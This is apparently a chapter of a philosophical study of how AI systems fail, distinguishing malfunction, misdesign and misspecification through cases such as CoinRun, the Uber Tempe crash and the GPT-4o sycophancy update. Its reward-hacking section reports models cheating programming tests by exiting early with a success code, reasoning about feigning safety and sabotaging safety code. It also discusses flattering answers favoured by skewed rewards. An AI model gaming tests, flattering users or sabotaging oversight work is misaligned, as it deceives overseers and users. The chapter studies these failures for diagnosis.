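Other philosophers do not require offspring. In a 2026 restatement of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that carrying the information helped the system to persist, to reproduce, or both. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* applies Nicholas Shea's theory to language models. Shea counts learning from feedback among the processes that can give something a function, which is plausible for animals. A dog that learns to sit for a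 biscuit has no rivals and leaves no copies of the habit, but the biscuits explain why the habit lasted.

Grzankowski and colleagues point to a formal similarity between learning and evolution. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each response has a number, and the system picks responses at random with probability proportional to their numbers. Each success increases the number for the response picked. Suppose two responses start at 1, a success adds 1, and only the first response succeeds. After eight successes the numbers are 9 and 1, so the system picks the first response nine times in ten. If the numbers instead count the animals that behave in each way, and each success is a birth, the same arithmetic describes a population in which 90 per cent behave in the first way.

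But a language model doesn't keep a separate number for each answer. One adjustment to its weights changes its responses to many questions at once, so an ability may survive only because it depends on the same weights as something that training rewarded. That ability would be a by-product, like the glint on the can opener. The theory can allow for by-products, but with billions of weights it may be very hard to tell which abilities are by-products.

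Millikan's requirement of a contrast is easier to meet. The training program adjusts the weights by calculating which small changes would reduce the error. This amounts to comparing the current weights with slightly different ones that nobody builds. Some ordinary reproduction also happens around training, because developers compare several versions of a model, release one and install many copies of it. Even if the objection succeeded, a model could still get a function by Millikan's second route, from the intentions of its makers.

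### Full marks for guessing

The function a model gets from its history depends on what its developers actually rewarded. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests developers use to judge models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If developers used such tests to tune or choose the model that gave the false birthday, its answer was a sensible guess that happened to be wrong, and "I don't know" would have been the worse response.

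"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know".

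The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. By the usual count of right answers, o4-mini is slightly better. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

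Under the second candidate, whether the false date is a failure depends on what training rewarded. It is a failure if the people ranking answers rewarded truth, but it may be what training favoured if the developers rewarded marks on tests of this kind.

### What the developer published

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. A 2025 edition ranked the possible outcomes of answering under uncertainty, with a confident right answer first, "no answer" in the middle, a hedged wrong answer below that, and a confident wrong answer last. The chatbot's reply to the museum ranks last by this standard, although a test that counts only right answers would score it the same as no answer.

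A published specification has advantages over training history as a standard, because anyone can read it and a customer can hold the company to it. De Ridder similarly thinks that a car buyer can base a complaint on the maker's word on the day of purchase. But we can use a specification to judge whether a model has failed only if it clearly states what the model should have done.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for places where specifications are unclear. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as business success and social fairness. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how far each response favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

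Models from different companies may behave differently simply because the companies want different things, so a better test of a specification is to compare models that should all follow it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also looked at five OpenAI models, and found that frequent violations of the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the five disagreed strongly. They traced some of the trouble to principles that contradict each other or can be read in more than one way. Even the three AI models that judged compliance agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to provoke conflicts, the results don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

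*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own specifications. It used the developers' own models as judges and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. Such a gap might come from the model, the wording of the specification or the judge. If two requirements conflict, any response will violate one of them, so the violation is no evidence that the model is at fault.

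OpenAI has since changed the kind of standard it sets. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

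Having fewer detailed rules leaves fewer chances for one rule to contradict another, and naming a foundation gives some guidance when values conflict. But this approach also makes violations harder to prove. The false birthday is an easy case because stating a guess as a fact is hard to reconcile with honesty. If the chatbot had expressed slight doubt about the date, reasonable readers could disagree about whether it was transparent enough.

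### The label and the novel

Suppose a novelist asks the same chatbot for a birthday for an invented Victorian botanist and also gets "14 May 1851". She has what she wanted. The same model gave the museum and the novelist the same answer, and the only difference is how they planned to use it.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, bases a model's functions on people's plans. An AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something, whatever task it was trained on. A part of the system has a function if it contributes to that use, even if nobody knows the part exists. The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in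 the sea, so on this view forming plates was a function of the minerals.

The argument for preferring such functions is that engineers who look inside a model usually care more about how it does its present job, and why it sometimes fails, than about what training once favoured. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own thought experiments strengthen the case. In one, a model has only had pre-training but, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a fully trained model. On their view, it lacks the functions that later training gave the other model. Both models would give the museum the same false birthday, and no test of their behaviour could distinguish them, so it would be strange if the museum had a complaint about only one.

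But deployment functions are too easy to acquire. If a man uses a chatbot to predict lottery numbers, predicting them becomes one of its functions, and it fails at that function whenever its predictions are wrong. Houkes and Vermaas avoid this result by requiring good grounds for believing that the plan will work, which the lottery player lacks.

The museum is a harder case. Chatbots get most well-known birthdays right, and the developer may have advertised the product as a source of facts. If so, the museum's assistant had some reason to trust the answer. If the developer also told users to check important facts, then checking was part of the intended use, and the assistant didn't do it. But a blanket warning is a poor defence when the developer knows that people rarely follow it and sells the product as a way to save time.

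### After the update

To judge a copy against its type, an investigator has to know which type it belongs to, and AI companies often change their models. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) proposes that two AI systems are the same if they have the same technical function, must meet the same requirements for working properly (such as accuracy, fairness and the ability to explain results), and meet them to a compatible degree. The rule also applies to one system at two different times. It builds on an earlier account by Carrara and Vermaas, who identify artifacts by their function and how they perform it in their setting.

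The law already depends on such judgements. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs an assessment before it goes on the market and another after a "substantial modification". In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, Ferrario (2026) imagines a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak brings in patients unlike those in the training data, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The provider says it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's rule, the clinicians are right unless the provider planned for these changes in the original requirements.

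Taken literally, the 2026 version of the rule is too strict. It requires a system to meet its requirements to the *same* degree at both times, so a system whose accuracy collapsed would no longer be the same system, and nobody could say it had got worse. Davies reached a similar conclusion about can openers that lose their hard wheel. The looser 2025 version requires "compatible" levels, which allows a system to deteriorate, but someone then has to decide how much deterioration is compatible.

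The rule does show why comparing copies can mislead. The provider in Ferrario's example has sold licences to twelve institutions. Once one hospital's engineers change their installation, a different answer from another hospital is no longer evidence of a damaged copy, because the two may no longer share a design.

Redeployment raises the opposite problem, since the function may change while the weights stay the same. If a city council installs the museum's chatbot to advise people on housing benefit, it becomes a different system with new requirements on the first day under Ferrario's rule. On a theory of copying, the model keeps its old function until people start copying it because it gives good advice on benefits. The council's residents and anyone who has to approve the installation need a standard before then.

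An update can also lead two people to judge the same event differently. Suppose that last week the chatbot said it did not know the botanist's birthday, and since an overnight update it has given the false date. The museum sees one product that has become worse, while an engineer sees two models and finds nothing wrong with the installed copy of the second. Treating them as two models is right for finding damaged copies, because only installations with the same weights and settings should behave alike. But the company kept the product's name, and the promises it made under that name still apply, so the museum can fairly judge this week's answer by last week's.

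## Telling misdesign from misspecification in machine learning

In the hospital story, training the model to predict cost was misspecification, and discarding the oxygen readings was misdesign. The two are easy to tell apart because the nurses knew what urgency was before anyone built a model. This is much harder when the training objective is the only exact statement of what the developers want, because the objective is also part of the process that produces the model.

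### Braking for a road sign

Engineers who study dependable computers drew this distinction long before machine learning became common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 article by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a system's function as what people intend it to do, and its functional specification as the description of that function. A system can fail by not complying with its specification, or by complying with one that describes the function badly.

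Specification faults, according to Avižienis and colleagues, include omissions, misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typing errors. A specification can also be too strict. The AAS, a planned replacement for the ageing American air traffic control systems, was originally allowed at most three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 changed the limit to five minutes. The project failed and wasted $1.5 billion, though Avižienis and colleagues also treat it as a prime example of an organisation's lack of competence for the job.

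Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, so a system can meet its written specification and still fail. The drawback is that people may recognise a specification fault only after it has done harm, and may then disagree about whether the specification was at fault. Avižienis and colleagues accept this and call failures "subjective and disputable".

Car makers have separate safety standards for hazards caused by malfunctions and hazards that arise when everything works. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking stops hard on a clear motorway. If a corroded connection in the radar produced a false signal, the hazard falls under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which covers "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. If the radar, wiring and program had no such faults but the system mistook a road sign for a vehicle ahead,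 the hazard falls under ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

ISO (2022) traces hazards of this kind to two sorts of insufficiency. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's short range or a program's poor recognition of objects. An *insufficiency of specification* is an inadequate requirement. For example, a car may mishandle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. These correspond only roughly to misdesign and misspecification, because even the longest-range sensor anyone can make has a limited range, and using it is not a design mistake.

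The older standard doesn't match malfunction in the narrow sense either. It covers systematic failures as well as random hardware failures, so it would cover a programming error in every car of a model, even though that is a design fault. ISO grants that one could interpret the newer standard's insufficiencies as systematic faults. It keeps them separate because the older standard assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers only departures from it. Even a thorough check of a car against its specification will therefore not show that the specification is dangerous.

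ISO notes that hazards without faults are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. ISO's later *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) deals with inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors together. That is sensible for making a car safe, but it leaves open how to tell the three apart when the component at fault is a trained model.

### A point for every metre

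The call-blocking app would keep blocking calls if its specification were destroyed. But a reinforcement learning program needs a reward to adjust the model's weights, and a different reward produces a different model. The reward both states a goal and guides training, and it may do one well and the other badly.

Suppose developers want a robot to carry boxes to a door. A robot that starts by moving at random will hardly ever reach the door, so a reward for delivery alone would teach it almost nothing. The developers therefore add a point for every metre the robot moves towards the door. They forget to subtract points when it moves away, so the robot learns to move back and forth in the middle of the room.

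This failure can accurately be described as either misdesign or misspecification, depending on what is treated as the specification. The developers could say that they correctly specified the task as delivering boxes and that the reward was a poor training aid, which would make the failure misdesign. But the training program adds up all the points, whatever the developers meant by them, and the shuttling robot scores very well. If the reward is treated as the specification, the robot satisfies it and the failure is misspecification.

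Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, then at the AI company DeepMind, offered vocabulary for this in *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The *ideal specification* is what the designers want, the *design specification* is what they use to build the system, and the *revealed specification* is the one that best describes what the system does. For the robot, the ideal specification is to deliver boxes, the design specification is to collect points for metres and deliveries, and the revealed specification is to shuttle back and forth.

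Only the ideal and design specifications set standards. The revealed specification describes a system's behaviour as if it were a requirement, so no system can violate it. A multiplication program that adds by mistake perfectly meets the revealed specification "add". The revealed specification still helps with diagnosis, because an investigator can compare what a reward favours with what the trained model seems to optimise for.

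*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt et al., 2021) took up these terms and defined misspecification as a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. It uses "specification" very broadly, to cover the learning environment, the reward and even the training algorithm. In one example, the designers want an agent to ignore the possibility of being interrupted. The Q-learning algorithm leads to this behaviour but a similar algorithm, SARSA, does not, so designers who choose SARSA have misspecified the training process by the paper's definition.

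It seems more natural to call this misdesign, because the designers knew what they wanted but chose a method that could not produce it. If the choice of algorithm is part of the specification, almost nothing a designer does can be a design error. The broad definition suits a paper meant to list the ways designers can get a system they did not intend, but an engineer deciding whether to rewrite the requirement or change the method needs a narrower definition.

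### What flattery is worth

A reward often combines several measures, and the designers decide how much each counts. Suppose a company scores its chatbot's answers for approval (how much users like them) and for accuracy, both from 0 to 1. The company intends approval to count for 0.3 of the total and accuracy for 0.7, but the training program uses 0.8 and 0.2. A user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the model can produce a flattering answer or a correct one.

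| | Approval | Accuracy | Score with the weights used (0.8 and 0.2) | Score with the intended weights (0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Correct answer | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.845 |

With the weights used, the flattering answer earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 and the correct answer earns 0.67, so training makes flattery more likely. With the intended weights, the correct answer scores much higher than the flattering one.

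The weights need not be exactly right. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has 1 − *w*, the two answers score the same when 0.3*w* = 0.55(1 − *w*), which makes *w* about 0.65. A company that wanted an approval weight of 0.3 but used 0.6 would still have rewarded the correct answer to this question. The break-even point differs between questions, so a moderate error in the weights may produce a model that is honest about business plans but flatters people about their poems.

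The same calculation shows that one choice reveals little. If the trained model flatters the user, an observer can infer at most that it behaves as if approval had a weight above about 0.65. If an engineer then finds that the training program used the intended weight of 0.3, something in the training other than the reward must explain the flattery, at least for this question.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call wrong weights *misweighting* and distinguish two other kinds of reward misspecification. An *ontological* misspecification uses a different measure to capture the same thing. For example, the chatbot's company might count thumbs-up clicks to measure whether an answer helped. A *scope* misspecification measures the right thing over too narrow a range. The company might ask users at the end of the conversation how satisfied they are, but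 never ask after they have put money into the business.

The kinds of misspecification matter because they need different repairs. Changing the weights will correct misweighting, but it will do little for a company that counts clicks to measure help, because clicks measure something else. A company with a problem of scope has to collect data it does not have.

Pan and colleagues also found that a misspecified reward can look harmless until the model becomes good at pursuing it. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded average speed when the real aim was short journeys. A larger model learned to keep its cars still so that the other cars could drive faster, which raised the average speed but made journeys much longer. In such a case, the weaker model's good results are poor evidence that the reward is right.

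Whether the chatbot's weights are a misspecification still depends on how they came about. If the company's written requirements gave approval a weight of 0.3 and a programmer typed 0.8, the requirements were right but badly implemented. If the managers chose 0.8 because they had not thought about business plans, the requirement itself was wrong. If they wanted approval above all because it brings customers back, the weights are exactly what they wanted, and the users are the ones with grounds for complaint. All three histories produce the same flattering model. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o for flattery, and nobody could have told from the scores alone which history it had.

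### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a model that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. The model wrote "let's hack" and passed the tests without solving the intended problems.

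MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, studied the wider effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents or instructions that described ways of cheating on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models, choosing tasks they knew allowed cheating. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early with the code that signals success, so that the grading software recorded a pass even though the tests had not run.

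The model learned to cheat on programming tests, as one would expect, but it also misbehaved elsewhere in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be safe. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks would work. It is useful here because it separates two failures that are often both called "reward hacking".

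The model's cheating is due to misspecification, because the reward gave full marks to programs that did not work. But the grading software has its own specification, which is to report a pass only when the tests pass. The early exit makes the grader report a pass when they have not, so the grader is misdesigned. The same bug is therefore a design fault in the grader and a specification fault for the model it trains. An engineer needs both labels, because the grader has to be repaired and the model then retrained.

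The sabotage is harder to classify. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the instructions the model received during training to present the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A sentence or two of instructions greatly changed the effect that rewarding the same cheating had on the rest of the model's behaviour.

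A faulty reward therefore cannot fully explain the sabotage. What the model learned from the reward also depended on how the researchers set up the training, which is a matter of design. The reward was still a necessary part of the explanation, and the study also found that preventing the cheating prevented the wider problem. An investigator who checked only the reward would have found a real fault but missed the easier repair, which was to change the training setup.

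### The coin at the end of the level

Sometimes the reward is right and the trained system still pursues something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, must get past obstacles and monsters, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

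This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions, although its training objective was correct on the cases it learned from. During training, the coin and the right-hand wall were in the same place, so an agent seeking the coin would have scored the same as one heading for the wall. Kenton and colleagues discuss a closely related worry, the *inner alignment problem*, which is how to close the gap between the objective developers train a system on and an objective the system may have acquired during training.

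The agent has not **malfunctioned** in the narrow sense, because every copy of the trained agent runs past the coin, so no copy is worse than its type. Someone watching the game would still naturally call this a malfunction, since the agent is supposed to fetch the coin, could easily do so, and doesn't. A theory that bases function on history may support that description, because the training program rewarded the agent for touching coins and never for touching walls.

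The argument for "malfunction" is stronger if the type is the training recipe and each trained agent is a copy. Kenton and colleagues mention research on what they call underspecification, where many different models do well on the same training data and on ordinary tests, but some of them do badly in new conditions. Suppose ten training runs differ only in their random starting weights, and nine produce agents that fetch the coin wherever it is. The tenth agent would resemble the can opener whose wheel the factory failed to harden, a bad product of a sound process. CoinRun does not fit this description well. Nothing in the training levels separated the coin from the wall, so an agent could have learned the right rule only by luck.

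Kenton and colleagues would call this misspecification, because they count behaviour in unfamiliar conditions as something designers can misspecify. Developers specify what they want partly through the examples a system learns from, and these examples were ambiguous. The obvious repair also changes the examples, by moving the coin around in some of the training levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues against this label on the grounds that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. The CoinRun reward was correct for the new levels as well as the old ones. If anyone had run it on the new levels, it would have given the agent nothing for reaching the wall. Calling examples misspecified whenever they are ambiguous would also mean that every trained model has a misspecified task, even the models that work, because any finite set of examples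 is compatible with countless rules.

**Misdesign** fits if the reward is the specification and the training levels are part of the method. The specification was adequate, but the method could not be relied on to produce an agent that met it. The fault was avoidable because a better method was available. The designers may have had no reason to suspect trouble. The coin's fixed position is obvious afterwards, but real training data contains thousands of such coincidences, and nobody can vary them all. This is a good reason not to blame the designers, but the design could still be unsound, just as software can have a bug that nobody could have found.

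Misdesign therefore seems the best label for CoinRun, by the same test that separated the two hospital models. To apply it, an investigator can score the behaviour that drew complaints against the developers' specification. The specification is at fault if the behaviour scores well, while the design, including the choice of training data, is at fault if the behaviour scores badly and every copy of the system shows it.

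The test can give a different result for a case that looks like CoinRun. When someone asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, it gave a meaningless answer as if the question made sense. Kenton and colleagues use this as another example of a system outside the conditions it was trained for. But GPT-3's training objective was to predict text, which did not require it to point out that a question makes no sense, and answering as if it did could be a good prediction. If the developers wanted GPT-3 to handle nonsense sensibly, their specification left that out. People later got better replies to that question and some others by putting examples of suitable responses in the prompt, though many nonsense questions still received nonsense answers.

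The test is least decisive for systems trained on human rankings, where the reward comes from a second model that predicts those rankings. This reward model may give a high score to an answer that the people themselves would reject. An investigator then has to decide whether the specification is the reward model's score or the people's judgement. The people's judgement is the better choice where it is available, because the developers built the reward model to follow it. On that view the reward model is misdesigned, much like the grader that an early exit could fool.

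### Wolves in the snow

Buda and colleagues propose a classification that starts from the parts of a machine learning system instead of from requirements. The parts are the training sample (the data), the training engine (the program that adjusts the weights, with all its settings) and the learned model. They assign errors to these parts as follows:

- **Errors of design** occur in the training sample or the training engine. Some are inconsistencies, such as a measure of error that does not suit the way the model produces its output. Others are omissions, such as a setting nobody chose, so that the program uses an unsuitable default.
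- **Errors of prediction** occur when the learned model's output differs from the true answer. Some are unavoidable. Others are bizarre, as when tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, too small for a person to see, made a good image classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence.
- **Errors of justification** occur when the learned model gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

An example of an error of justification is a classifier that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. The wolves in the training photographs often stood in snow, and an analysis showed that the classifier relied on the background. It could do well on its tests as long as the wolves in the test photographs also stood in snow.

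This case has the same structure as CoinRun. Snow was correlated with wolves, as the coin was with the wall, and the labels on the photographs were all correct. But here somebody found the fault by examining how the classifier reached its answers, before it was exposed by misclassifying a husky in snow. The category is valuable because a test of outputs alone would have missed this fault. Calling a correct answer an error is consistent with Jansen's definition of having a malfunction. Under that definition, which covers the umbrella in the hall, a thing can have something wrong with it before it fails.

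Buda and colleagues also claim that a learned model, unlike ordinary software, has no functional specification level of its own. Its functions emerge from the training data, as if training automatically found out what the customer requires. They conclude that one should always assess the model together with the data and the engine that produced it.

The claim is right about how the model works, because nobody writes down the rules it follows, but it is less convincing about the model's purpose. The hospital required a ranking by urgency before there was any data, and that requirement applied to the finished model. If the model's only specification were whatever emerged from training, the model would always meet it. Buda and colleagues avoid this result by reintroducing people's intentions. They define an *implementation miscomputation* as any part of the system implementing the designer's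 intentions badly, and an *instruction miscomputation* as the output conflicting with what the user asked for.

Buda and colleagues illustrate both with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, it produced realistic photographs of varied people. When they asked for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoons of male characters, including a tomato, holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the prompt produced realistic images that included a knife. They suspect that measures against violent and biased images were responsible. If so, somebody specified that the system should avoid such images but didn't specify carefully enough how it should handle requests for images of people cooking.

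Their scheme has no separate category for a fault like that, and the hospital's cost label is also hard to classify under it. They divide errors in data into inconsistency and incompleteness. The missing oxygen readings are a case of incompleteness, but the cost records may have been complete and consistent. Those records measured the wrong thing, and checking the quality of the data would not have revealed it.

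In the *Singapore Consensus*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann follow traditional safety engineering in separating specification (how the system should behave), design (how to build it) and verification (whether it meets its specification). They pair specification with *validation*, which checks that the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. A chatbot that flatters people exactly as its weights of 0.8 and 0.2 require would pass verification, and only validation could show that the weights were a mistake. The *Consensus* therefore places reward hacking and flattery under specification.

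These schemes disagree most about training data. The text that developers collect from the web contains falsehoods and prejudices. Kenton and colleagues treat such text as misspecified data, Buda and colleagues would call its faults errors of design, and Casper and Mindermann discuss its selection under design and implementation. The disagreement is partly about words, but it can be settled case by case by asking whether the developers had any other statement of what they wanted. For a model trained only to predict web text, the text is the nearest thing to a specification, so false text misstates the goal. The developers of a current chatbot also publish rules that require honesty and train the model further to follow them. They use web text as a raw material, so false text is closer to a flaw in the material than to a misstated goal.

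## Deciding whether the system or its designers failed

An investigator usually begins with a complaint and a few logs, and has to work back from them to what the developers wanted. The definitions of malfunction, misdesign and misspecification lead to six questions:

1. What was the system supposed to do, and by whose account? The evidence is in contracts, manuals, advertisements and published specifications, which may conflict.
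2. Did people use it properly, under the conditions its designers intended? To answer this, one needs the instructions that users received and a record of what they did.
3. Do other copies do the same? Somebody has to give the same input to other installations, often enough to allow for ordinary variation.
4. Could the design meet the specification? Engineers can test it on many cases like the one that went wrong, and check whether the necessary information reached the part that made the decision.
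5. Did the specification capture what people wanted? The people who set it, and those who have to live with the results, can look at behaviour that satisfies it and say whether they are content.
6. Could any design have achieved the purpose? A comparable system that achieves it is good evidence that one could. A scientific reason why none can is good evidence that the purpose was hopeless.

The order matters because most of these questions depend on earlier answers. Nobody can call a use improper without knowing what the system was for, and comparing two copies proves little if the owner of one has been misusing it. Comparing copies also takes much less work than retesting a design, and if they differ, a technician may be able to fix the problem the same day.

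Asking first whether the purpose was achievable makes most sense when the purpose is hopeless, since there is no point in comparing two chatbots that both fail to predict lottery numbers. More often, a purpose is achievable up to a point, as with ranking emergency patients, and finding out how many errors are unavoidable takes much the same tests as examining the design.

A system can have more than one fault, so finding one doesn't end the inquiry. A car may have both a cracked catalytic converter and a misleading manual, and replacing the converter won't correct the manual.

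### When the servers disagreed

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained that its answers had got worse. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice about two bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September.

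Anthropic later described three faults, listed in The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

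The standard is unusually clear in this case because Anthropic holds the three kinds of chip that run Claude to strict standards of equivalence, according to snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a summary of the company's own account. A customer should therefore get equally good answers whichever chip handles the request. Users were asking ordinary questions, and most requests to the same model were unaffected, so some installations were malfunctioning in the narrow sense. Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had put a remedy in place for each fault by 12 September. Retraining the model would have been pointless because the faults were in the systems around it.

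Someone could object that a bug is a design error. The faults were traced to routing, configuration and compilation, the step that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. A server with a wrong setting has malfunctioned, like the hospital server on which a technician chose the wrong temperature unit. A server with a compilation error is harder to classify, because every server that runs the same compiled program may share the error. It has malfunctioned compared with other installations of Claude, but compared with other servers running that compiled program, it is a normal example of a bad design. Both descriptions are true. The first fits the customers' complaints, which were about Claude, and the second is more useful to the engineers who have to correct the compilation.

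Copies of the system that work properly also give bad answers, so the problem looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problem internally.

### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates American transport accidents.

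The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds it repeatedly changed the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as something standing still or travelling along the next lane.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the system predicted that she would be in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer round her. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this because the company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. Then the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car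 was travelling at 39 miles an hour just before it hit her.

According to Uber, the system was supposed to drive a mapped route while a person in the driver's seat watched for mistakes. The conditions were as intended, since the road was dry and lit and Uber allowed testing at night. But the system was not being used as intended, because Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road and she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe.

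An inquiry that stopped after finding improper use would have missed most of what was wrong with Uber's car. Nothing suggests that this car was worse than the company's others. It reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, technicians had recalibrated it five days earlier, and Uber's other cars of the same model ran the same software.

The next question is whether the design or the specification was at fault. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's documents, which state that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross away from a crossing. Taken alone, this suggests that a requirement was left out. But according to the NTSB's final report, although the software assigned no destination to pedestrians who were not near a crossing, it could still predict that one would walk across the road if it kept recognising her as a pedestrian. It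 never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions seems the more serious weakness, because it would also have endangered a cyclist whom the system kept reclassifying. Any adequate requirement for a self-driving car includes predicting where moving things will go. The software had the information to do this but discarded it, much as the hospital's loading program discarded the oxygen readings. This is misdesign, and it was avoidable, since Uber changed the software after the crash to keep those positions.

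The braking failure, by contrast, was a misspecification. If the system calculated that it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, Uber's rules did not let it brake as hard as those limits allowed just to make the collision less severe. The system followed this rule in Tempe, but the rule failed to capture what nearly everybody wants from a car that is about to hit someone. The crash therefore involved improper use by the operator, a bad tracking method and a bad braking rule, and correcting any one of them would have left the others in place.

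### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. ("Sycophancy" is the usual word in AI research for flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty.)

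The update itself behaved this way, not just a damaged copy of it. It is harder to say what the model was supposed to do, because OpenAI had more than one standard. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

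The update succeeded by those measures but failed by OpenAI's published Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

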